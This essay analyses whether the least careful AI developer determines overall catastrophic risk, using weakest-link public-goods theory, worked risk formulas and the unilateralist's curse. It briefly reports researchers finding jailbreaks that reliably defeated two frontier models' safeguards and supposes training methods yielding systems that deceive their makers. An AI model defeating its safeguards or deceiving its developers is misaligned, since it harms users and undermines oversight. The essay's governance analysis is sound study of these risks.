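# Whether the least careful AI developer sets the overall risk

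## What the argument claims and where it came from

A small number of companies and state-backed laboratories build the most capable AI systems. They differ in how thoroughly they test a system before release, how well they guard it against theft and how seriously they take the chance that it does great harm. A recurring argument in AI governance is that the overall risk depends much more on the least careful of these developers than on the average or the most careful. If nine developers take every precaution and one takes none, that one may still cause the disaster the others worked to avoid.

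Economists call it the weakest-link rule when the protection everyone in a group gets equals the lowest effort any member makes. AI does not obviously follow this rule. The argument that it does works only if several conditions hold at once.

### The terms

A catastrophe here means harm on a global or near-global scale that falls mostly on people outside the organisation that caused it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower bar. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, either of which a single country could suffer on its own. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design or cyber-offence, the experts' mean estimate was a 21.5% chance of catastrophic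 harm within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues describe such figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, so the estimate is better read as a sign that many informed people take the possibility seriously than as a measurement of how likely it is.

A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. In his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* at the end of 2025, Adam Gleave of the research non-profit FAR.AI named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the three major developers of proprietary models, with the makers of Grok not far behind.

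An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. The developer cannot recall the copies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that others can also train the model further until its built-in safeguards no longer work. So a developer with good intentions can publish a model and have no influence over how carefully other people use it.

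A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Having one is weak evidence of care. An undated forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, compares two companies' statements about security. DeepMind reports the level of protection that its own framework recommends, and xAI asserts that its safeguards would stop a motivated thief without state backing. Neither company justifies its statement. The post accepts DeepMind's as credible and rejects xAI's as very implausible. That is one commentator's judgement, but a reader could not have told from the two statements alone which company to believe.

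The least careful developer is the actor most likely to cause a catastrophe among those able to build or obtain a dangerous system. A careless laboratory with a weak model therefore does not qualify. "Careless" can mean low effort (skipping tests to save time), poor judgement (testing, and wrongly concluding that the system is safe) or bad intent (wanting to do harm), and these call for different remedies.

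### Why a developer bears only part of the harm it risks

An externality is a cost that one party's decision imposes on others who had no say in it. Suppose a release would earn a developer $10 billion but carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If the developer is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is $5 billion, so the release looks like a good decision to the company even if it is neither malicious nor stupid. The externality also works in reverse, because a developer that delays a release to make it safer bears the full cost of the delay but gets only a small part of the benefit.

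An undated introduction to AI governance from AI Safety Fundamentals, a course programme, also argues that a developer that cuts corners to deploy first stands to get all the gains of deployment while bearing only a small fraction of the added global risk. Saeri and colleagues found a matching pattern in the answers of their expert panel, which assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable.

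This has a limit, because a disaster that kills everybody would also kill the developer's staff and owners, which gives them a strong private reason to avoid it. AI Safety Fundamentals suggests that self-preservation might be motive enough for adequate safety work if competition were under control. But that motive only affects developers who believe in the danger, so it doesn't correct poor judgement.

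### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Several actors can build or obtain a dangerous system.
2. One failure can harm everyone.
3. The actors differ in care.
4. Nobody can reliably stop the worst of them.
5. Therefore the worst of them counts most.

The argument assumes that several actors will have advanced AI. This would be false if protective technology became cheap and widespread before anyone caught up with the leading developer. The evidence so far suggests that others catch up quickly. According to AI Safety Fundamentals, Huawei released a language model of comparable size about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and roughly six developers, some of them in South Korea and Israel, had done so within another half-year, though the Chinese models may have performed considerably worse. More recently, Gleave observed that the number of developers at or near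 the frontier was growing, which surprised him because training runs had come to cost hundreds of millions of dollars and companies had become much more secretive. Actors who cannot afford to build a system may still download or steal one.

The argument assumes that a single unsafe system could do more than local damage. Otherwise, the world could absorb some bad developers, as it absorbs some bad drivers. But a disaster might also have no single developer at fault. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a group that deploys a powerful system for managing machine-learning development. The system lacks some key ability, so it is not dangerous on a global scale by itself, but in combination with a second group's decisions the result is a system that humanity cannot control. Neither group is solely responsible. Ranking developers from best to worst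 would not locate the problem in such a case, since two middling developers could produce it together.

The argument assumes that some developers are less careful than others. If all were equally careful, or equally careless, the average developer would describe the risk as well as the worst one, though the danger would not necessarily be smaller. The differences may be smaller than the developers' reputations suggest. Gleave's team found jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that defeat a model's safeguards, that worked every time on both Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, within a week or two of starting to test each. He also credited both companies with extra safeguards that make attacks meaningfully harder in the most sensitive areas. The difference between a guarded model and an unguarded one may therefore be large for an amateur, but a determined expert could get what he wants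 from either.

The argument assumes that nobody can stop the least careful developer from causing serious harm. This would be false if governments could shut down a reckless project in time, or if defences could absorb whatever it released. Whether the assumption holds probably depends on the kind of harm. For cyberattacks, Gleave hopes defenders will use AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. For biological and similar weapons, he puts more weight on safeguards in the models, because people are "a lot more expensive and harder to patch than software". On that view, a careless developer matters much more for engineered pathogens than for hacking tools, and the question of whether the least careful developer sets the overall risk may have no single answer.

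### Yudkowsky's three kinds of strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of machine intelligence, worked out much of this logic in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. It appeared as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic. He sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. Some require unanimous cooperation, so one defector or a small group can wreck them. He called these unworkable and noted that people propose them anyway. Majoritarian strategies require most people or most countries to cooperate, and can succeed given decades of work. Local strategies require only enough talent, will and money in one place to finish a specific task. He usually preferred local strategies because he thought raising $100 million was hard but vastly easier than changing world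 politics.

Which kind AI requires depends, for Yudkowsky, on what a single system can do. He called a system Friendly if it did not want to hurt people, and described four scenarios:

| Scenario | What an unFriendly AI can do | What Friendly AIs can do | Who has to get it right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majoritarian | The first one cannot cause a catastrophe alone | A majority can protect humanity from a few bad ones | Most developers |
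| Easy local | The first one cannot cause a catastrophe alone | Even one, with the help of human institutions, can fend off any number of bad ones | One developer |
| First mover | The first past some threshold can wipe out humanity | The first past the same threshold can prevent or contain hostile ones | Whoever gets there first |
| Unanimous | A single one can destroy humanity despite all protection | None can stop people from building more | Everyone, indefinitely |

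The argument appears in its pure form only in the unanimous scenario. Researchers keep building one AI after another, which Yudkowsky compared to dealing cards from a deck until, sooner or later, the ace of clubs turns up. Yudkowsky thought this combination unlikely, a point that later users of the argument tend to leave out. He expected sharp jumps in machine intelligence and planned for the first-mover scenario, in which the fastest developer determines the outcome and a reckless developer who finishes third has no say in it. Recklessness still matters there, because skipping safety work may save time, and someone has to succeed "before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard".

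Yudkowsky also held that whether a lone defector can cause a global catastrophe is a natural fact about the technology, which people can no more decide than they can the speed of light. That seems too strong. What one actor can do depends partly on how well everyone else has prepared, and Gleave expects the level of capability that counts as dangerous to rise as society becomes more resilient. Yudkowsky's remark that the raw materials for AI are already everywhere, even in wristwatches and dishwashers, no longer holds either, at least for frontier systems. The training costs Gleave gives limit how many developers can build these systems, but not how many people can download the finished models.

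Gleave's own version of the argument is that "for a lot of risks we're only as safe as the least safe model". He was thinking mainly of misuse, since people who want to do harm will gravitate to the most vulnerable model. He concluded that every model above an absolute threshold of dangerous capability has to be safe, not only the most capable ones. This is narrower than the claim that the worst developer decides everything, and easier to defend. It concerns models that are already available and attackers who can choose among them, and it doesn't assume a sudden leap in intelligence.

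### Three claims that people run together

The claim that the least careful developer sets the overall risk may mean that this developer causes most of it. That follows from the premises only if the gap in care is also wide or there are few developers. If twenty developers had nearly equal chances of causing a disaster, each would account for about a twentieth of the risk.

A different claim is that the least careful developer makes the others less careful. AI Safety Fundamentals describes how this race to the bottom can happen. A developer who expects a rival to deploy something unsafe has a reason to cut corners and deploy first, even if it understands the danger, because it thinks its own system would be less harmful. Carelessness elsewhere can also serve as an excuse. In an invented story in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a company's chief risk officer warns that its protections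 against misuse are too weak for the next model, and an executive replies that competitors have done much less, so whatever the company does already goes beyond what is expected. The story shows how this could happen but isn't evidence of how often it does. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave competition a mean severity of 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5, the same as dangerous capabilities.

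If dragging-down is strong, the least careful developer could do most of its damage by frightening a more capable developer into causing a catastrophe, without ever causing one itself. Fear of a reckless rival might have this effect even if no such rival exists. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that an American effort to reach human-level AI first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation, and that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right about China, fear of a rival can lower standards even when the rival does little to cause it.

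The remaining claim is that effort reduces risk most when it goes to the least careful developer. This does not follow from either of the other two, because the least careful developer may also be the hardest to influence. A modest improvement at a cooperative laboratory could then increase safety more than a large campaign aimed at a hostile one. Yudkowsky is the clearest example of someone who accepted that one failure could be fatal but did not draw this conclusion. He wanted the effort to go into a single project that would solve the problem first.

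How well such effort works also depends on why a developer acts dangerously. Among the approaches AI Safety Fundamentals lists, informing developers about the risks might correct poor judgement, and legal or economic penalties could push a company that does too little because others would bear the harm. Neither would do much to stop an actor who intends harm. The most promising approach on the list for that case is to slow the spread of the capability itself.

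## How the risks of several developers add up

How much the rest of the world benefits when one AI laboratory doubles its safety effort depends on how that effort combines with everyone else's. Economists have studied the same problem for public goods, such as clean air or national defence, which benefit everybody, including people who don't contribute to them. The standard theory assumed that contributions add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that they often combine in other ways, and he described two.

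### Sum, minimum and maximum

Carbon emissions are a simple example of a sum. A tonne that one country avoids helps the climate as much as a tonne that any other country avoids, so only the total matters.

Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the overall level of protection, rather than the sum of all contributions. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks retells Hirshleifer's example of Anarchia, a low-lying island whose inhabitants each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so building the other dykes higher than that one adds no protection.

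Under the best-shot rule, everyone's protection depends only on the strongest single effort. If an asteroid is heading for Earth and one country deflects it, everybody is saved, and other countries' weaker attempts add nothing.

There are also cases in between. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his original article, ranked the contributions from the smallest, x1, to the largest, xn, and gave each one a weight:

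X = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn

Here X is the protection everyone gets. If every weight is 1, X is the ordinary sum. If w1 is 1 and the other weights are 0, only the lowest contribution counts, which is the weakest-link rule. If the weights fall gradually, the lowest contribution counts most but the others still count. Much of the disagreement over careless AI developers is about how fast these weights fall.

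The rule also affects how much people choose to contribute. Under a sum, everyone is tempted to leave contributing to others. That doesn't work under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can make up for what you leave out. Brooks reproduces a textbook game in which each of two players can pay 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 only if both do. If both contribute, each gains 1. A player who contributes alone loses 1, and if neither contributes, both get nothing. So contributing is worthwhile only if you expect the other player to contribute. Hirshleifer concluded that people fall short of the ideal contribution by much less under the weakest-link rule than under a sum, and by more under the best-shot rule. This is fairly encouraging, but it depends on the players wanting roughly the same thing, since if one islander wants only a low dyke, everyone gets only that much protection.

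AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, applied the five types of public good in Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* to AI safety in a world where governments lead the development of superintelligence. It compared the technical work of making such a system safe to asteroid defence, where one good solution serves everyone. It put the political side under "mutual restraint", alongside the non-use of nuclear weapons, because countries would have to refrain from seizing the benefits for themselves. It did not class any part of the problem as weakest-link. That may be mostly a matter of labels, since one defector can ruin an agreement to refrain from something, just as one low dyke can let the sea flood an island. Barrett's weakest-link examples include securing nuclear materials, which looks a lot like guarding a dangerous model against theft.

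Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, treat different parts of AI safety work as different kinds of public good. Shared standards for assessing safety need many contributors. Breakthroughs, such as in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), are best-shot goods. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are weakest-link goods, because unsafe development in any one place could endanger everybody, as a disease outbreak can. This division seems right, because one laboratory can invent a safety technique for all the others, but each laboratory has to apply it itself.

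### An experiment on weakest-link contributions

Hirshleifer's optimistic result is most plausible when everyone knows how much effort is enough. Nobody knows this for AI. *All it takes is one* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which the required level of effort is uncertain.

The subjects, 580 university students in Vienna, played in groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The first ten tokens a student contributed cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost 50 cents each, while every token contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. In the weakest-link groups, each member had to reach the threshold individually. In the summation groups, only the group's total had to reach a threshold, which was ten times as high. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per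 person. Others knew only a range, either 14 to 16 or 10 to 20, with each whole number equally likely. Before deciding, the students told each other how much they intended to give, but they were free to give a different amount.

The average chance that a group reached its threshold was as follows:

| What students knew about the threshold (tokens per person) | Weakest-link groups | Summation groups |
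| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 15 | 90% | 60% |
| Between 14 and 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Between 10 and 20 | 15% | 50% |

The weakest-link groups did very well when the threshold was known, as Hirshleifer would have predicted. Uncertainty about the threshold made their results much worse, but it made no statistically significant difference to the summation groups.

The average contribution in the weakest-link groups barely changed, and the damage came from the few people who gave least. When the students knew the threshold, nobody gave fewer than 10 tokens. When it could lie anywhere from 10 to 20, 5% of them gave nothing, and 40% of the groups contained somebody who gave too little for the group to have any chance. You would expect about that many, because if each of ten people has an independent 5% chance of giving nothing, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%.

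Pledges helped, but groups still usually failed when the threshold was uncertain over a wide range. With a known threshold, the weakest-link groups succeeded 30% of the time in an earlier round without pledges and 90% of the time with them. With the wide range, pledges raised the average chance of success from 2% to 15%.

It's unclear how much of this applies to AI companies. The students weren't rivals and couldn't win a market by giving less than the others, so the experiment probably makes cooperation look easier than it is for competing developers. On the other hand, developers can watch each other for years and adjust, whereas the students got no feedback between rounds. The experiment also imposed the weakest-link rule, so it provides no evidence on whether AI follows that rule.

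### Combined risk for separate developers

To find out, start with the chance that each developer causes a catastrophe in some stated period, say ten years. Call these chances p1, p2 and so on up to pn. Developer 1 avoids causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − p1, developer 2 with probability 1 − p2, and so on. The chance that they all avoid it is the product of these numbers. The combined risk, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe, is whatever remains:

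1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

This formula assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that whether one developer causes a catastrophe tells you nothing about whether another will.

According to the formula, five developers with a 20% risk each have a combined risk of 67%, and an improvement by any of them lowers it. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the five would be no more dangerous than one, and only an improvement by the riskiest developer could lower the combined risk.

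Two examples show how much the overall risk depends on developers other than the least careful one. The inputs in both examples are invented and are not estimates of anyone's actual risk.

| Invented group of developers | Combined risk | After halving each of the small risks | After halving the large risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four at 1%, one at 20% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 13.5% |
| Twenty at 2%, one at 10% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 36.6% |

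In the smaller group, the riskiest developer does account for nearly all of the combined risk, which is 1 − 0.99^4 × 0.80. If the four careful developers each halved their risk, the total would fall by less than two percentage points, while halving the fifth developer's risk would cut it by almost ten.

In the larger group this is no longer true. One developer is still five times as risky as any of the others, but the twenty others together add far more risk than it does. A campaign focused on the least careful developer would therefore leave most of the risk in place.

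When all the risks are small, the chance that two developers both cause a catastrophe is tiny, so the combined risk is close to the sum of the individual risks. The riskiest developer then accounts for more than half of the total only if its risk exceeds the sum of all the others. This is true in the smaller group, where the riskiest developer's risk is 20 and the others add up to 4, but not in the larger group, where the figures are 10 and 40.

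When risks are large, adding them counts the overlaps more than once, so the larger group's risks sum to 50% but its combined risk is 39.9%. A more exact test compares the riskiest developer with the combined risk of everyone else. The twenty developers at 2% have a combined risk of 33.2%, so removing the twenty-first would do more good than removing all of them only if its own risk were above that. Each new developer raises this threshold a little, so the riskiest of thirty developers can be a small part of the overall risk.

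### Why the riskiest developer may still be the best target

Suppose someone can remove one percentage point of risk from any developer in the smaller group. Removing it from the developer at 20% lowers the combined risk by 0.96 points, while removing it from a developer at 1% lowers it by 0.78 points. The riskiest developer is the better choice because an improvement at a careful developer makes no difference if the careless one causes a catastrophe anyway. But the advantage is modest, and it almost disappears when the risks are smaller. In Hirshleifer's terms, the weights on the two developers are 0.96 and 0.78, whereas a strict weakest-link rule would make them 1 and 0, so independent risks combine much more like a sum than a minimum.

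Removing a percentage point of risk therefore lowers the combined risk by about the same amount whichever developer it comes from, so concentrating on the riskiest developer needs another justification. One may be that this developer has more risk to remove. The four careful laboratories in the smaller group have four percentage points of risk between them, and if they eliminated all four, the combined risk would still be 20%.

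The other possibility is that the least careful developer needs fewer resources to remove each percentage point of risk. A model called *Safety and performance with competing managers* shows how this could work. Each manager buys an amount of safety, s, and has a probability s/(1 + s) of avoiding an outcome that is bad for everyone. The probability that all the managers avoid it is the product of their individual probabilities, as in the combined-risk formula. A manager with 4 units of safety therefore has a 20% risk, and one with 99 units has a 1% risk. One more unit lowers the first manager's risk to 16.7% and the second's to 0.99%, so it removes more than 300 times as much risk when the less careful manager buys it.

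This argument assumes, without measurements, that safety work has diminishing returns, though it seems plausible that a laboratory's first basic tests catch more than its hundredth refinement. It also assumes that the developer will accept the extra unit of safety work, which a developer with poor judgement or bad intent may not.

### When the riskiest developer alone sets the risk

The weakest-link rule does hold exactly if all developers face the same unknown danger, because their risks are then not independent. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models this case. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and a catastrophe occurs if any of them reaches a critical level of looseness, which is unknown but the same for everyone. If the loosest developer is below that level, so are all the others, so the chance of a catastrophe depends only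 on the loosest choice.

Polborn's historical example is the fear among physicists in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Whether this was physically possible didn't depend on whether the American or the German project built the bomb. If a bomb of a given size wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, a smaller one wouldn't either, whoever built it.

If the invented developers faced a single shared danger like this, the smaller group would have a combined risk of 20% and the larger group 10%. In the larger group, halving the riskiest developer's risk would then lower the total to 5%, while halving the risks of the other twenty would not change it. The advice about whom to improve therefore reverses depending on whether the risks are independent or shared.

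Real AI risks are probably a mixture of shared and independent risks. If a widely used training method tends to produce systems that deceive their makers, every laboratory using it shares that danger. A botched test or a stolen model is much more specific to one company. When developers' failures tend to occur together but don't always do so, the combined risk lies between the highest single risk and the figure for independent risks, which for the larger group means between 10% and 39.9%. For given individual risks, the more the developers' failures overlap, the lower the combined risk is and the larger the share of it that comes from the riskiest developer.

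Deliberate misuse can also produce a weakest-link rule. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, describe two countries that want to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy. The enemy tries the least guarded source, so extra guards at the other source do no good. Gleave's point about misuse follows the same logic. It holds only if the attacker can tell which model has the weakest safeguards, can get access to it, and finds it capable enough for his purpose. The rule fails if the attacker uses the most popular model instead, because better safeguards on that model then prevent harm.

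Brooks raises a more basic objection: even the island of Anarchia doesn't obey the weakest-link rule. An islander can build a dyke all the way round his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. If two people share a square island equally, each would have to build the equivalent of three sides instead of two. This costs half as much again for the same height, but a neighbour's low dyke no longer matters. The equivalent in AI would be a defence that works even when somebody else's system fails, perhaps one built by a careful leader. In some models of AI races, only the winner's safety counts, so a careless developer who loses adds no direct risk.

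### What goes into one developer's risk

So far each developer's risk has been a single number. Care is only one part of it. A simple way to separate the parts is to write the risk as

p = 1 − (1 − f × c)^k

where f is the chance that a deployment goes seriously wrong, c is the chance that such a failure grows into a catastrophe, and k is the number of deployments in the period. Better safety work lowers f. Greater capability raises c, because a more capable system can do more damage before anyone stops it. When the result is small, p is roughly f × c × k, so a developer that makes ten times as many deployments has to be ten times as careful with each one just to stay where it was.

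In another invented example, the first of two laboratories is careful and has a very capable model. Its deployments go seriously wrong one time in a thousand, and half of those failures would be catastrophic. It makes 100 deployments, so its risk of causing a catastrophe is 4.9%. The second laboratory puts in little effort and has a much weaker model. Its deployments go seriously wrong one time in fifty, but only 1% of those failures would be catastrophic. It makes ten deployments, so its risk is 0.2%. Each of the second laboratory's deployments is twenty times as likely to go wrong, yet the first laboratory is more than twenty times as likely to cause a catastrophe. If "least careful developer" means the one most likely to cause a catastrophe, the term would describe the more careful laboratory.

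If the second laboratory had a model as capable as the first one's and nothing else changed, the second laboratory's risk would rise from 0.2% to 9.6%, about twice that of the careful first laboratory. Its low effort hardly mattered while its model was weak, but would now be the largest single danger, even though the laboratory had not become more careless.

Counting deployments is harder than it looks from the formula. Copies of one model share the same flaws, so if one copy behaves well in some situation, the others probably will too. Treating a thousand copies as a thousand independent risks therefore overstates the total risk. New models and new kinds of use are closer to independent risks. The developer of an open-weight model can't count its deployments.

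## Why the most optimistic developer decides when anyone can act alone

The formula for combined risk takes each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe as given. Part of that chance comes from misjudging whether a step, such as releasing a model, is safe enough. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that when any one of several actors can take a step alone, the step gets taken more often than it should, even if all of them are unbiased and want what is best for everyone. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

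"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives an example in which any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which affects all twenty. The term "unilateralist's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins it and has therefore probably paid too much.

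### A worked example

Suppose several developers each estimate a step's value to the world. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and a developer proceeds if its estimate is above zero. If the step is harmful, a developer proceeds only when its error is large enough to make the step look beneficial. If the errors are independent, the formula for the combined risk also gives the chance that at least one developer proceeds.

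If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error in judging it. A single developer proceeds 15.9% of the time, so each is right in about five cases out of six. But the chance that at least one developer proceeds is 57.8% with five developers and 82.2% with ten.

The opposite mistake, missing a beneficial step, becomes very rare. If the step is worth +1, the group misses it only when all five developers are too pessimistic, which happens about once in 10,000 cases.

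These figures depend heavily on how bad the step is relative to the errors in developers' estimates. If its true value is −3 and the errors stay the same, the chance that at least one of five developers proceeds is only 0.7%. The curse is therefore mainly a problem for close calls and for dangers that people judge badly, which may well include extreme risks from new technology. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that rare disasters leave little data, so estimates depend on each actor's model and can differ widely. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the chance that at least one developer takes a step worth −3 would be 57.8%, the same as for the step worth −1 in the original example.

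### A dangerous developer that is only mistaken

All five developers in the example have equally good judgement. The one that proceeds is the one that made the largest optimistic error, and next time it may be a different one. Nobody could have picked it out beforehand from its motives or its safety effort. It is also sincere and will appear so. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm". His decision alone was enough, even though many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't.

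If one of the five developers halved its typical error, the chance that at least one of them wrongly proceeds would fall only from 57.8% to 51.0%. If all five did, it would fall to 10.9%. This weakens the case for concentrating on a single bad developer.

Who the developers are matters more if one of them is consistently too optimistic. Suppose one of the five overestimates by 1 on average. That developer then takes the harmful step half the time, and the chance that at least one of the five does rises to 74.9%. Removing that developer would help a lot, but the chance that at least one of the other four takes the step would still be about 50%. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, treats this kind of optimism as a separate problem from the curse, though a real group of developers could easily have both.

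### Shared errors and visible decisions

AI developers read the same research, run similar tests and hire each other's staff, so their errors are probably not independent. This lowers the chance that somebody takes the harmful step, just as overlap between dangers lowers the total risk. The chance would be about 41% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and 15.9% if they were identical.

But shared errors make agreement less reassuring. A majority would vote for the step worth −1 only 3.1% of the time if the five errors were independent, but 15.9% of the time if they were identical, because everybody would then vote the same way.

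Seeing what others decide can help if people draw the right conclusion from it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post on the game theory of the curse, uses a simpler set-up in which any of several scientists can publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each has a private impression of which it is. Suppose these impressions are right 75% of the time, and one scientist thinks the paper is good but sees four colleagues decline to publish. If the colleagues all followed their own impressions, four impressions are against the paper and one is for it, so the chance that it is good is only 1 in 28.

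AI developers rarely get evidence this clear. A rival that hasn't released a model may have judged it too dangerous, or may not have finished it. Developers would have to announce which steps they had declined to take, and why, for others to learn from their restraint.

### The proposed remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in such a situation should be less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel out the curse. They describe three ways to follow it.

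The first is to share evidence and reasoning. If the five developers averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would wrongly proceed only 1.3% of the time. But some information is dangerous to spread, and people often disagree even after seeing the same evidence.

Another approach is for each developer to assume that its own choice decides the outcome. That choice makes a difference only if no other developer would take the step, so the developer should estimate the step's value given that all the others have judged it harmful. It would then proceed only if its own estimate exceeded a threshold above zero. When the true values of steps vary as much as the errors do, Bostrom and colleagues put the best threshold at 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, at least one of four developers would take a step worth −1 only 8.8% of the time, compared with 49.9% with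 a threshold of zero, and at least one would still take a step worth +1 94% of the time. The developers wouldn't have to communicate, though each would need a rough idea of how many others there were.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains that this reasoning can be circular. If everybody decides to stay silent whatever they think, you can't infer anything about the others' views from their silence, so you have reason to trust your own judgement again. People with a favourable impression can avoid this problem by acting only some of the time. With fifteen scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, each one who thinks the paper is good should publish with a probability of about 15%. On the post's formulas, somebody then publishes a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all followed their impressions, but a good paper goes unpublished about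 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong in less than 2% of cases.

The post concludes that only naive actors suffer the full curse, and it cites research finding that firms in federal auctions responded quite rationally to the winner's curse. I doubt AI developers would do as well. A firm that bids too much loses its own money and can do better at the next auction, whereas much of the harm from a catastrophic release would fall on other people.

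The remaining remedy is for each developer to act as the group decides, even if they disagree. The group might decide by law, custom or vote, or each member might imagine how a vote would go and follow that. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the curse, because only one person's error then matters. The table compares these arrangements for the five developers in the example, assuming independent errors.

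| How the five developers decide | A step worth −1 goes ahead | A step worth +1 goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one can act alone | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| One arbitrary member decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| They average their estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Any one can veto | 0.01% | 42.2% |

A majority vote does almost as well as averaging, and nobody has to reveal evidence or change their mind. But it is hard to decide who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to take a step leaves out people who decided early on that it was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability. This seems a serious problem for AI, because anyone who thought nobody should build advanced AI had little reason to found a company that builds it.

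A vote also helps less if a developer ignores the result. If four developers abide by the vote and the fifth acts on its own judgment, the harmful step goes ahead about 17% of the time. That is far below the 57.8% when all five act alone, but more than five times the rate when all five comply. National laws have the same weakness, since the country with the most favourable view of a step is the most likely to allow it.

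### Vetoes, excess caution and dissenters who were right

The last row of the table shows the curse in reverse. When any one of the five can block a step, the most pessimistic estimate decides, and the group loses a beneficial step 57.8% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues define the curse to include such cases and give the UN Security Council as an example. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applies the point to censorship. If each member of a reviewing panel can stop an author from publishing, the panel can make the same kind of error as authors who publish on their own judgement. A safety regime that required every reviewer's consent would have this fault too. It might still be worth having for irreversible steps, because developers can propose a blocked release again later but can't undo a catastrophic one.

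Some critics think that people are already too reluctant to act alone. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, another forum post, lists pressures against it that include loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. A general principle of conformity would add to these pressures. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct to about the right degree, in which case deliberately conforming more would be too much. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle would do harm where there is already too much conformity. It is doubtful that AI companies conform too much, since they earn money by releasing products.

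History also has many lone dissenters who were right. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* names Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile warning as a false alarm in 1983, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The 2013 version of the curse paper admits that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and calls this embarrassing. It replies that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that science may in effect have been one large bet that happened to turn out well.

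I think a better reply is that these cases are not much like releasing a dangerous technology. Petrov helped prevent an irreversible step. A hospital could try hand-washing on one ward and stop if it did no good. Armstrong similarly says that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Over-optimism does little harm when later checks correct it, but Armstrong named future AI as a field where society had not yet put such checks in place.

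The 2013 paper also raises the worry that conformity helps already powerful groups act together. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would rather see fall apart. A norm of deferring to colleagues could likewise discourage a whistleblower at an AI company.

### How well the model fits AI

Bostrom and colleagues' model best fits publishing an open-weight model or a dangerous technique, because one publisher is enough and nobody can undo it. It fits private training and controlled release less well. The model assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it, but a well-guarded release may do good where a careless release of a similar model would do harm. Sometimes there is no single step to judge. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* warns of "AI pollution", which builds up from many separate deployments until it causes a disaster.

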